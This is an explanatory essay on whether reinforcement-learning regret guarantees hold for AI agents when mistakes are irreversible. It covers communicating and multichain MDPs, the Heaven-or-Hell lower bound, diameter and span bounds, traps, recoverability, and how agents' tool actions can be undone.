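# Do regret guarantees apply to AI agents in a world with irreversible mistakes?

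## What regret guarantees promise and what they assume about the world

In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that improve by acting and observing the results, regret is the reward an agent misses because it did not know from the start what to do. Theorists have proved that certain algorithms lose less and less reward per step, until they do about as well as an agent that knew its environment all along. Most of these proofs assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. It is an open question whether this assumption holds in the world where companies now deploy AI agents.

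### An agent, its environment and its regret

For example, an agent might maintain a company's servers. Once a minute it observes the *state* of the system: which machines are running, which software versions they have and how full their disks are. It picks an *action*, such as restarting a machine, installing an update or leaving everything alone. It then receives a *reward* between 0 and 1, here the share of customers' requests that the servers answered in that minute. The system moves to a new state, partly by chance, since the same update may work one day and crash a machine on another.

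A Markov decision process (MDP) formalizes this picture. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each pair of state and action, a reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities don't depend on how the system reached its current state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "restart any machine that has stopped responding, otherwise do nothing".

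An agent that knew all the probabilities could calculate the best policy. The learning agent does not know them and has to explore, which means taking actions to learn their effects and not because they look best. Regret puts a figure on what this costs. Let g be the highest average reward per step that any policy can sustain in the long run, and R(T) the total reward that the agent has collected after T steps. Bartlett and Tewari (2009), in *REGAL*, write the regret as

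Regret(T) = g·T − E[R(T)],

where E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that chance might do. If the best policy answers 99% of requests and the agent, over its first 1,000 minutes, collects a total reward of 900, its regret is 990 − 900 = 90, the equivalent of an hour and a half of complete outage.

A good guarantee is a proof that regret is *sublinear*, written o(T), meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average loss per step falls to zero. Suppose regret equals the square root of T. After 10,000 steps the agent has lost 100, or 0.01 per step. After a million steps it has lost 1,000, which is more in total but only 0.001 per step. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound of this shape, multiplied by factors for the size of the environment and the difficulty of moving around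 in it. In the earlier conference version, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner stress that they count the rewards the algorithm earns while it learns, whereas much other work judges only the final policy. Rewards during learning matter for an agent on live servers because customers are using those servers from the first minute.

Such a bound limits the total loss but not any single loss, so it allows a whole day offline in the first month as long as the total shrinks relative to the time elapsed. It also doesn't cover an agent that could have done well but acted in a way that made this impossible, unless assumptions about the structure of the environment rule out such cases beforehand.

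### How the states connect

A server with two states, up and down, can illustrate the main kinds of MDP. Suppose first that, whatever the agent does, the server occasionally crashes and a hardware watchdog later restarts it. The agent chooses only between two cache settings. This MDP is *ergodic*, meaning that the system keeps returning to every state under every policy.

Without the watchdog, the server stays down until the agent restarts it. If the agent never does, the server stays down forever, so the MDP is no longer ergodic. It is still *communicating*, which means that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. The agent can bring the server back up by restarting it, and crashes take it down again. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) points out that the definition of ergodic differs in one word, with "every" policy in place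 of "some" policy. The communicating condition is therefore much weaker.

If we add a third state, the initial installation, which the server leaves within minutes under any policy and never re-enters, the MDP is no longer communicating. It is still *weakly communicating*, which means its states divide into a core, where some policy leads from any state to any other, and a remainder that every policy leaves for good. This is the widest class for which Bartlett and Tewari think regret guarantees are possible, and *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) still describes it as one of the most general settings with positive results. Guarantees are possible here because g has the same value from every state. Whatever the agent has done so far, it can still achieve the best long-run rate, so it loses only the reward it misses while recovering from a mistake.

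The condition describes how states are connected and does not guarantee a good outcome. If every policy eventually burned the data centre down, the burnt data centre would be the core, g would be the reward received there, and every agent would have negligible regret.

In the final case, the agent has a command that erases the only copy of the customer database. An agent that never runs the command can keep the service going indefinitely, but after it has run the command once, no policy leads back. This MDP is not even weakly communicating, and is usually called *multichain*, or simply a general MDP. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) distinguishes two uses of "multichain". The loose use covers any MDP. The strict use requires that, under at least one policy, the system has two or more separate sets of states,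 each of which it never leaves once inside. A communicating MDP can meet the strict definition. For example, if a server never crashes by itself and the agent can switch it on and off, the policy "leave it alone" keeps a running server running and a stopped one stopped, even though the agent could flip the switch at any time. A theorem about multichain MDPs therefore does not necessarily cover irreversible mistakes. One has to check whether some states have no way back, as may be the case in the setting of *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025).

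### Other things that "ergodic" means

Many papers write "ergodic" where textbooks write "communicating". Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe the essence of ergodicity as the possibility of reaching any state from any other "by following a suitable policy", which is the communicating condition. The difference matters when someone objects that the real world is not ergodic. Strict ergodicity requires a system to recover under *every* policy, including one of never repairing anything. Hardly any system meets this condition, but regret bounds do not need it. Moldovan and Abbeel make the much stronger claim that most physical systems fail even the weaker communicating condition, because they would break before the agent had explored much.

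A third sense of "ergodic" comes from the physicist Ole Peters's work in economics. A process is ergodic in this sense if one very long run yields the same average as many parallel runs. The standard illustration is a coin game in which heads adds 50% to a player's wealth and tails takes away 40%. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, but a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their original wealth. Over a long game, almost every player loses nearly everything, while a very few become enormously rich. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Ergodic Reward Increments* (2025), Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, including Peters, trained a widely used learning algorithm on a version of the game in which the agent chooses how much of its wealth to stake. Over 100 runs of 1,000 rounds, each from a starting wealth of 100, the mean final wealth was 115 and the median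 was 0.00025. When they rewarded the agent for growth in the logarithm of its wealth, the median rose to 5,645.

This kind of ergodicity is a property of the rewards, and it can hold when there is no way back from a state and fail when there is one. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a system that stays in its starting state forever and gives a reward of 1 per step in every state. No state leads to any other, yet the average reward over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. The server with a switch is communicating, but it is not ergodic in this sense under the policy "leave it alone". If half of all such servers start in the "up" state, the average reward over servers is 1/2, while each single server gets either 1 at every step or 0 at every step.

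The two ideas overlap when something can be destroyed. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can take a short route, with a 1% chance per trip that someone in the crowd destroys it, or a safe route that takes twice as long. The short route earns about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the short route has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 trips. Measuring regret over a long period already penalises the short route, because a destroyed robot earns nothing while the reference policy keeps delivering. The coin game raises a more basic question, whether expected reward is the right thing to maximise at all, and answering it doesn't tell us whether mistakes are reversible.

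### The Heaven-or-Hell problem

*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) shows why regret guarantees need some condition on the environment, using an MDP with three states and two actions. From the start state, one action leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step, and the other leads to Hell, where it is 0. The agent can't leave either state, and it knows everything about the MDP except which action is which. The maintenance agent would be in this position if it had to run one of two scripts with meaningless names, without documentation or a test machine, knowing that one moves the database to a faster disk and the other destroys it along with every backup.

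Let a fair coin decide which action leads to Heaven. Before its first choice the agent has observed nothing that depends on the coin, so it picks action 1 with some probability p that is the same in both cases. If action 1 is the good one, the agent's expected reward over the T steps after the choice is pT. If action 2 is the good one, it is (1 − p)T. The average of the two is

½·pT + ½·(1 − p)T = T/2,

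whatever p may be. An agent that knew the answer would collect T. The expected regret is therefore T/2 for every algorithm, and since this is an average over two possible worlds, each algorithm has a regret of at least T/2 in one of them. The loss per step stays at one half however long the run.

Neither more computing power nor a better exploration method helps, because the agent learns which action is good only after choosing. Prior knowledge reduces the regret, but an agent that is rightly 99% sure of the good action still has an expected regret of T/100, which also grows in proportion to T. If a third action, "wait", kept the agent in the start state at a reward of 0.9 per step, an agent that waited forever would be safe but would still lose 0.1 per step, because regret is measured against the reward in Heaven.

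Bartlett and Tewari give a simpler reason why general MDPs allow no guarantee, which is that the agent might find itself in a state from which it can't reach the best states. Osband and Van Roy avoid this objection by comparing the agent only with policies that start in the same state. Their example still rules out a guarantee, because the agent's first step permanently separates it from the reference policy.

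### Ways around the problem

Every guarantee of sublinear regret must therefore make an assumption that either rules the problem out or alters it. Plaut and colleagues say that nearly all of learning theory assumes agents can recover from any error, and they sort the usual assumptions into a few groups.

The best-known assumption is that the environment is communicating or weakly communicating, and Jaksch and colleagues rely on it. If ten steps led from Hell back to the start, an agent that made the wrong choice would lose about ten steps' reward once and would then know to avoid that choice.

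Another assumption is that someone periodically resets the environment. The agent then lives through episodes of H steps, and the system returns to a starting state after each one. An agent that picks Hell in the first episode loses H and picks Heaven in all the others. Engineers provide such resets when they restore a test server from the same disk image every night. Osband and Van Roy suggest that one can often impose episodes on a continuous process, such as setting a power plant's production levels, with each day as an episode. That is reasonable for production levels, which begin afresh each morning, but not for lasting damage, because a turbine that broke on Monday is still broken on Tuesday.

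Some guarantees also make a less visible assumption, that regret can be measured from the agent's current state alone. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) compares the best value obtainable from each state the agent visits with the value of what the agent goes on to do. Future rewards are discounted, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, an eternity in Heaven is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so an agent that chooses Hell adds at most 100 to its regret at that step. After that, even the best policy available in Hell earns nothing, so the agent's regret stops growing. He, Zhou and Gu acknowledge that an agent may get stuck in bad states within its first few steps, and that their bound then does not ensure that it learns a good policy. They consider this a fundamental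 limitation of learning in such a setting.

*Asymptotic optimality*, the property of eventually acting as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up, has the same feature. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note that an agent that walked into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal there, and say this seems unavoidable for learning in environments without a way back. Hutter had discussed Heaven and Hell a decade earlier in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where he proposed counting the fatal choice as one wrong decision instead of T lost rewards, which he called fairer "in a sense". It is fairer to the agent, which had no means of knowing, but it does not reduce the loss to the company whose database is gone.

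The remaining families give the agent help, either advance knowledge of which actions are safe or a mentor, a trusted person or system that it can ask what to do. An agent working outside the laboratory without such help cannot count on resets either, since no one can return a company's customers to the state they were in last night. A guarantee that covers its whole loss must therefore rest on the communicating assumption. Whether that guarantee applies depends on whether the real world is close enough to a communicating one, where the agent can get back from whatever it might do without losing too much.

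## How guarantees weaken when recovery is slow or sometimes impossible

An environment can be close to communicating in three ways. First, the agent may be able to recover from every mistake, but sometimes only after a long repair, which lengthens the time before a guarantee becomes useful. Second, the environment may contain *traps*, actions or states that permanently remove a substantial part of the value the agent could have had, but the agent may rarely enter them. Traps limit how long a guarantee stays useful. Third, the model may include states that no policy can reach, which cause some algorithms to fail but barely affect others.

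### The diameter

Auer and colleagues, in the 2010 paper with the square-root bound, introduced the *diameter* as a measure of how hard it is to get around an MDP. Let N(s → s′, π) be the number of steps that policy π takes to get from state s to state s′. Then

D = max over s ≠ s′ of ( min over π of E[N(s → s′, π)] ).

D is the average number of steps the slowest trip between two states takes, when the agent follows the fastest policy for each trip. An MDP is communicating exactly when D is finite. If the maintenance agent acts every ten seconds and its slowest trip is restoring a wiped server from backup, which takes ten minutes, then D = 60.

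Their algorithm, UCRL2, relies on optimism. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, works out which MDPs fit these counts, and picks the one with the highest achievable average reward. It follows the best policy for that MDP until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state, and then it picks again. The agent either earns the high reward or collects observations that contradict its optimistic guess. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that most algorithms with regret bounds similarly explore without regard to risk.

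The diameter matters because a wrong guess may lead the agent into a bad part of the MDP, from which it needs up to D steps to return. Auer and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the chance of failure that the user will tolerate. They also prove a limit on what any algorithm can achieve. Whatever the algorithm, some MDP with the given S, A and D causes it an expected regret of at least

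0.015 · √(D · S · A · T),

provided that T is at least DSA and the other numbers are not too small. Without constants and logarithms, the upper bound is DS√(AT) and the lower bound √(DSAT). Both grow with the square root of T, and a larger D delays the fall in the average loss. If D is infinite, the upper bound is infinite too and rules nothing out.

### Why a large diameter need not mean slow learning

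The diameter D depends even on trips that no sensible policy would make. For example, if the maintenance agent could return its server to a ten-year-old configuration, but only after a year of searching for parts, that trip alone would raise D to more than three million steps.

Bartlett and Tewari therefore replace D with the *bias span*. The bias h*(s) of a state is the total reward that an optimal agent gains or loses, relative to the long-run average, because it started in s. The span is the difference between the best and the worst starting state:

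sp(h*) = max h*(s) − min h*(s).

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is never larger than D, because an agent in a bad state can always travel to a good one and loses at most 1 per step on the way.

The span can be far smaller than the diameter D. Suppose the server's old software answers 99% of requests and the new software answers all of them. Each attempt to upgrade succeeds with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and there is no way to downgrade. The agent needs 1,000 attempts on average and loses 0.01 during each, so the span is 10. The diameter is infinite, because no policy leads back to the old software. Bartlett and Tewari use a two-state MDP of this kind to show that the diameter can exceed the span by any amount. Their regret bound is of order sp(h*)·S√(AT), so it still applies here.

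*Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) refines the bound differently, using a "local diameter" for each state so that a long travel time in one part of the MDP doesn't raise every state's contribution to the bound.

If the server earns nothing while the agent repairs it, the agent loses almost a full unit of reward at each step of the repair, so the span is almost equal to D. The span gives a better guarantee than D when the slow trips are unnecessary, or when the server keeps most of its service running during the repair.

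The span is also hard to know beforehand. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that no algorithm can reliably find a tight upper bound on the span within any number of samples fixed in advance. The proof uses two MDPs so similar that an algorithm can't reliably tell them apart from the samples, but with different best policies and therefore different spans. An operator therefore can't simply measure the span to find out when a guarantee will take effect.

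### Slow repairs

Some rough arithmetic gives a sense of the times involved. Take S = 20 states, A = 5 actions and ten-second steps, and ask when the average loss falls to 0.1 per step. At the best possible rate, regret is about √(DSAT), so the average loss is √(DSA/T). This reaches 0.1 when

T = DSA / 0.01.

If the longest repair takes ten minutes, D is 60 and T is 600,000 steps, or about 69 days. If it takes a year, D is about 3.15 million and T is about 31.5 billion steps, or 10,000 years. In both cases the agent needs 10,000 times as long as the longest repair.

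These figures are worst-case orders of magnitude, not theorems, and they leave out constants. The constant in the lower bound is small, and the proof of that bound requires at least ten actions, so the bound does not strictly rule out a fast learner here. The calculation mainly shows how the waiting time grows with the repair time.

*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) proves that not knowing the span delays an algorithm's guarantee. Without that knowledge, an algorithm can't guarantee the best rate in every environment before about sp(h*)²·SA steps. The paper also shows that learning is much faster in a deterministic environment, where each action always has the same result. There the total regret of an algorithm that knows the span stops growing at about sp(h*)·SA, apart from logarithms. The table applies both results to the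 same example, assuming that the server earns nothing during repairs, which makes the span about equal to D.

| Longest repair | D | Best rate, span known | Best rate, span unknown | Deterministic, span known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 60 | 69 days | 69 days | 7 days |
| One day | 8,640 | 27 years | 2,400 years | 3 years |
| One year | 3.15 million | 10,000 years | 300 million years | 1,000 years |

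The last column reflects the number of state-action combinations to try, which is 100 with 20 states and 5 actions. If the agent tries each combination once and every trial leads to a ten-minute repair, it loses 6,000 steps, a tenth of the 60,000 steps in about seven days.

The guarantees proved for particular algorithms take effect later than the table suggests. For UCRL2, with all constants included and 95% confidence, the guaranteed average loss falls to 0.1 only after about 18 million years, even with ten-minute repairs. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gave the first practical algorithm that reaches the best rate without being given the span. Zamir and colleagues point out that this algorithm's bound has the best rate only once T exceeds sp(h*)¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰, which in the example is about 6 × 10⁸³ steps. The algorithm from Zamir and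 colleagues lowers the threshold to sp(h*)²S³A, which here is 144 million steps, or about 46 years.

A regret guarantee is a proven upper bound on losses, and an algorithm may do far better than the bound, but confidence that it will has to come from tests or experience rather than from the theorem. The guarantee could in principle matter within the life of a product if the agent's mistakes take minutes to repair, but not if they take a year, even though the environment is still communicating in the strict sense.

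### Rare traps

If an agent can reach even one trap, the diameter D is infinite, and any regret bound that depends on D places no limit on regret. An agent that seldom goes near the trap may still do well for a long time.

Suppose the agent enters a trap with a chance p at each step, and earns nothing afterwards. If it enters at step t, it loses the remaining T − t steps. Adding up p·(T − t) over all steps gives an expected loss of about

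pT²/2,

as long as pT is small. Let p be one in a million. Over a run of 100,000 steps, or 12 days, the expected loss is 5,000 steps, 5% of the run. Over 10 million steps, about three years, the agent is almost certain to fall into the trap. Its chance of escaping is about 1 in 22,000, and on average it loses 90% of the run.

With slow repairs, patience helps, because the average loss falls as T grows. With traps the average loss is about pT/2 and rises with T. An agent that faces both has a best moment, after which its average performance gets worse. Adding the two losses gives roughly

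√(DSA/T) + pT/2.

For ten-minute repairs and p = 10⁻⁶, the sum is smallest after about three weeks, when it is 0.27, so it never falls to the target of 0.1. For the sum to ever meet that target, p would have to be below about 1 in 20 million with ten-minute repairs, or about 1 in a trillion with year-long repairs. Like the figures for slow repairs, this arithmetic is illustrative and leaves out the constants.

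A regret guarantee is therefore informative about an agent in a world with traps only if T is far above DSA and far below 1/p. The range of T that meets both conditions may be wide or empty.

The number p depends on what the agent does as well as on the environment. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) studied this in simulated robot tasks where the share of the environment that was irreversible could be adjusted. In one task, a robot arm pushed objects around a table. As the goals moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents trained without resets, but stayed at zero for agents trained with them. With a shelf added below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table just as often, but the arm could always recover them.

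In another task, a moving point had to pass a region that pulled it in with more force than it could resist. One method, which plans with a learned model of the environment, fell into this trap while exploring. Its final policy crossed the region at high speed and never got stuck, so its p was zero. This result is encouraging for agents that can learn about traps in a simulator, but a single physical robot that got stuck while exploring would never have reached the final policy.

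The chance p may also fall over time as the agent learns. Shaik and Venkataraman write the chance of surviving t steps as the product of the chances of surviving each step. If the risk never drops below some fixed positive level, this product goes to zero. If the risk falls so fast that its sum over all future steps is 0.01, the agent has about a 99% chance of never entering a trap. Its expected regret is then at most about 1% of T, which isn't sublinear, so the usual kind of theorem would not cover it. A 1% loss would be acceptable for many purposes, so the lack of a sublinear guarantee does not by itself show that an agent will do badly. But the operator needs evidence about the total risk, which a regret bound for communicating environments does not provide.

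### States that no policy reaches

An MDP can also be non-communicating because of how someone defined its states. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of a standard test problem in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. Its 500 states are all the combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination, but 100 of them can never occur from any permitted start. Because these states are unreachable, the diameter is infinite, even though nothing in this world is dangerous or irreparable.

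Such states harm UCRL2's performance even though the taxi can never enter them. The algorithm is optimistic, so it assigns the highest possible reward to states it has never observed and treats them as places that some action may lead to. It therefore keeps trying to reach them, and in the experiments its regret grew in proportion to time. When the 100 impossible states were deleted, the same algorithm learned normally.

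Their algorithm, TUCRL, limits this optimism. With S states and A actions, if the agent has tried an action in some state more than about √(t/SA) times by step t without reaching a new state, TUCRL assumes that the action cannot lead from there to any unvisited state. After a million steps with 20 states and 5 actions, the threshold is 100 tries. The threshold rises with time, so TUCRL occasionally treats these transitions as possible again and resumes exploring. Apart from an early phase of heavier losses, its regret is of order √T and depends on the diameter of only the part of the MDP where the agent can travel.

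The theorem for TUCRL requires the agent to start in a part of the MDP where every state it can reach has a way back to the start, although the abstract describes the algorithm as efficient in any finite MDP. The result therefore solves the technical problem of states the agent can't enter, but it doesn't cover traps, which the agent can enter but not leave.

Fruit and colleagues also prove a limit on agents that don't know which states they can reach. In their example, an agent can settle for an average reward of 1/2, or keep trying an action that has an unknown chance ε of leading to a state worth 1 per step. Trying pays off in the long run if ε is even slightly above zero, but every attempt is wasted if ε is zero. The agent can't tell from a thousand failures whether ε is zero or one in a million.

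No algorithm can do well both when ε is zero and when it is above zero. If an algorithm finds the better state in time polynomial in 1/ε whenever ε is above zero, its regret can't grow only logarithmically when ε is zero. If it gives up early enough to achieve logarithmic regret when ε is zero, then in some environments where the better state can be reached, its regret will grow linearly for an exponentially long time. The maintenance agent faces the same choice when a server is barely working and a repair script has failed a thousand times, because it can't tell from its own observations whether the repair is very slow or impossible.

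This limitation comes from not knowing that the environment is communicating, since an agent that does know can achieve logarithmic regret. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a lower bound for algorithms that learn in every communicating MDP, and *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) gives an algorithm that matches it. The algorithm's regret after T steps grows as K·log T, where the constant K depends on the MDP. Between a thousand and a million steps, log T only doubles, while √T grows more than thirtyfold. But the result holds only in the limit of very large T. K is also a discontinuous function of the MDP, so two almost identical environments can have very different constants.

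### Where recent results stop

Theorists have recently improved guarantees for environments where the agent can recover. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal, 2026) proves the first bounds on how much experience an agent needs when it learns from one continuous run in a weakly communicating MDP. Most earlier results of this kind required ergodicity or a simulator. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) improves the regret bounds for agents that must also respect constraints. It leaves open whether its central theorem extends to multichain MDPs, because a key step relies on a policy that keeps the system within a single connected set of states, and multichain MDPs may have no such policy.

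For MDPs with traps, the results depend on giving the agent a simulator or a mentor. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, call low regret in general MDPs "trivially impossible" for an agent that learns as it goes. They instead give the agent a simulator, where it can try any action from any state any number of times. It can then learn a near-optimal policy for any finite MDP. The number of trials depends on the span and on a new quantity, the longest average time that any policy spends in states it will eventually leave for good. Plaut and colleagues prove sublinear regret in multichain MDPs for an agent that can ask a mentor.

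*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* attributes the difficulty of the Heaven-or-Hell problem to the agent visiting the state of choice only once. A simulator helps by letting the agent visit that state again, and a mentor helps because they may already know the right choice.

### Counting costly mistakes

The bounds in D depend on the worst trip in the MDP. If one of the 100 state-action pairs leads to a year-long repair and the other 99 are harmless, D is still 3.15 million. In a deterministic environment, an agent that tried the bad action once would lose a year and then avoid that action. Its average loss from the mistake would fall to 0.1 after ten years, whereas the bound behind the last column of the table gives 1,000 years to reach that level.

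To address this weakness, one proposal from AI alignment research is to make regret bounds depend on how common irreversible and nearly irreversible departures from the optimal path are. Serious but reversible mistakes count as "quasi-traps", which behave like traps over short periods. The agent would begin with actions it knows to be safe and use what it learns from them to establish that other actions are safe. It would be optimistic about an untested action only if trying it could do little harm, and otherwise assume the worst.

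This was proposed as a research direction, without a theorem. Bounds of this kind would fit the maintenance agent better than D does, since most of its actions are harmless and a few are disastrous. They would cover true traps only where the agent can learn enough about dangerous actions from safe ones. A test machine or good documentation can make that possible.

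## Which real mistakes cannot be recovered from

Under the second law of thermodynamics, physical processes increase the total entropy of the world, so in practice the world never returns to an exact earlier state. When the maintenance agent restarts a server, the chips give off heat, the disk wears a little and a power station burns more gas. If recovering from a mistake meant reversing all of these effects, no mistake would be recoverable. The real world would then not be a communicating environment, and the regret bounds for such environments would not apply to it.

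But a state in an MDP has to include only what affects future rewards and transitions. The heat a server has given off affects neither, so a model can treat a restarted server as back in its old state. Disk wear does matter, because a worn disk is more likely to fail. A model can ignore wear only if someone keeps replacing the disks. That takes energy and materials from outside, though the sun will supply energy for longer than any product will last.

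Recovery in practice therefore requires only *effective reversibility*, which means that someone can make up for an action's lasting effects on what matters, even though the exact prior state never returns. This definition answers the thermodynamic objection, but it does not specify which effects matter or how long making up for them may take.

### Traps as lost value

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines traps by the value they destroy. Let V(s, γ) be the highest discounted value that any policy can obtain from state s, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. The best value obtainable after taking action a in state s is

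Q(s, a, γ) = (1 − γ)·r(s) + γ·E[V(s′, γ)],

where r(s) is the reward in s and s′ is the next state. As γ approaches 1, the distant future counts for more and more, and Q approaches a limit, Q⁰(s, a). The actions with the highest Q⁰ in a state preserve all the long-run value. Every other action enters a trap.

Suppose a working server earns 0.99 per step. If the agent restarts it, the server earns nothing for a few minutes and then 0.99 again. Q⁰ is therefore 0.99, the same as for leaving the server alone, so restarting isn't a trap. Erasing the only copy of the customer database is a trap because it lowers Q⁰ to 0. Installing better software that nobody can uninstall is irreversible, but it isn't a trap because it doesn't reduce long-run reward.

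At least one action in every state has the highest Q⁰, so an action can be a trap only if the agent had a better one. The most extreme consequence of the second law of thermodynamics is the heat death of the universe, in which no usable energy remains. It creates no traps if every policy ends there with a reward of 0 forever, because Q⁰ is then 0 for every action.

Unfortunately, by the same calculation, erasing the database isn't a trap either, since that server too would have ended at a reward of 0. Even killing wouldn't be a trap if the reward depended only on people now alive, because all of them will eventually die. Under a definition based only on the infinite future, a loss doesn't count if it would have happened sooner or later.

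The remedy is to keep γ fixed below 1 and calculate the share of the value that an action destroys. If an action stops all reward for d steps and everything then returns to normal, that share is 1 − γ^d. The table gives the share for several planning horizons. The horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, roughly the period over which rewards still carry much weight.

| Planning horizon | One-day outage | One-year outage | Permanent outage |
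|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.3% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 10 years | 0.03% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 100 years | 0.003% | 1% | 100% |

The heat death lies so far beyond these horizons that it carries practically no weight, and erasing the database is a trap again. Whether a loss is a trap is also now a matter of degree. A year-long outage is as bad as a permanent one for an agent that plans a month ahead, but a minor setback for one that plans a century ahead. The theory doesn't fix the share at which a loss becomes a trap, so someone has to choose it.

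### Ignorance and chance

Whether an action is a trap also depends on how the modeller divides up uncertainty. In the earlier example, one of two scripts with meaningless names destroys the database. In the Heaven-or-Hell calculation, each way of assigning the names was a separate possible environment. In each environment one script is a trap, and the agent's expected regret is T/2.

Now suppose the modeller describes a single environment, in which running either script triggers a fair coin toss that determines whether the database is lost. The reference policy is chosen with full knowledge of this environment, but the result of the toss can't be predicted, so the policy's expected reward is only T/2, the same as the agent's. Both scripts have a Q⁰ of 1/2, so neither is a trap. The agent's expected regret is zero, even though the company loses its database exactly as often as before.

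Medicine has more realistic cases. A drug might kill one patient in 10,000, all of them carriers of a rare gene variant. If the model treats these deaths as chance, a system that prescribes the drug to everyone may have no regret. If the model instead treats each patient's genes as an unknown fact about the environment, the reference policy is chosen with knowledge of who the carriers are, and every death adds to the regret.

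The second description is more useful if a genetic test exists, because the system could then have learned something that would have saved the patient. If no test exists, the same number of people die under either description. An operator therefore learns little from a claim that an environment contains no traps until they know which uncertainties count as chance in the model.

### Recoverability

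Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, states a condition on the environment that asks directly whether value can come back, without mentioning paths between states. It applies to very general environments, in which the next observation may depend on the whole history and not just on the current state. Let V*(h) be the highest discounted value that any policy can still obtain after history h, π* the optimal policy, and h_t the history up to step t. An environment is *recoverable* if

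sup over π of | E under π* of V*(h_t) − E under π of V*(h_t) | → 0 as t → ∞.

The formula compares an agent that has followed the optimal policy from the beginning with one that follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the optimal one. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected future rewards approaches zero as t grows.

An agent stuck in Hell can be asymptotically optimal and still have regret that grows in proportion to time. Leike proves that this can't happen in a recoverable environment, where an asymptotically optimal agent has sublinear regret, given some conditions on discounting. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) applies this result to Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly draws an environment at random, weighted by how probable it considers each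 one, and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. The paper calls the recoverability assumption "unavoidable" for its regret bound.

Because the formula uses the worst policy, a single destructive command can make an environment count as unrecoverable even if the agent never runs it. An operator may be able to make the environment recoverable by withholding permission for that command. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends partly on the agent's permissions, and it becomes harder to meet as operators grant more of them.

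Recoverability also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a repair takes ten steps, during which the server earns nothing. With ordinary discounting and a planning horizon of 1,000 steps, the agent loses about 1% of the remaining value during the repair. This loss is the same at step one million as at step one thousand. Because it never shrinks to zero, the environment is not recoverable, even though every mistake takes only ten steps to repair.

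The condition can hold if the horizon lengthens over time. For example, Leike gives a discount function that weights the reward at step t by e^(−√t)/√t. Under this weighting, the ten-step repair loses about 5% of the remaining value at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step one million. The horizon must still grow more slowly than the time elapsed, or the agent might keep exploring for a fixed share of its whole life. With a suitably growing horizon, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent can't fully observe the environment's state.

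In an unrecoverable environment, even an agent that knows everything can have linear regret, because discounting makes it short-sighted. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent can either maintain a machine and earn 0.8 per step forever, or skip maintenance and earn 1 per step for 20 steps, after which the machine burns out permanently. Scaled by 1 − γ, the discounted value of maintenance is 0.8 and the value of skipping it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, so the optimal discounted policy destroys the machine. After 1,000 steps the agent has collected 20 instead of 800, and learning could not have prevented the loss because the agent already knew what would happen.

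### Restoration and compensation

Leike's condition concerns the value that remains and says nothing about how anyone would bring it back. For software agents, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, work out in detail what undoing an action takes. They classify the calls that AI agents make to tools such as file systems, databases and messaging services. An action allows exact restoration only if it meets three conditions:

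- Someone has recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The party whose powers are in question can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

These conditions are not always met together. An audit log might list every record that the maintenance agent deleted, which meets the first condition, but the agent might not have permission to write to the database. Recovery then depends on a person with that permission, who might be asleep or no longer with the company.

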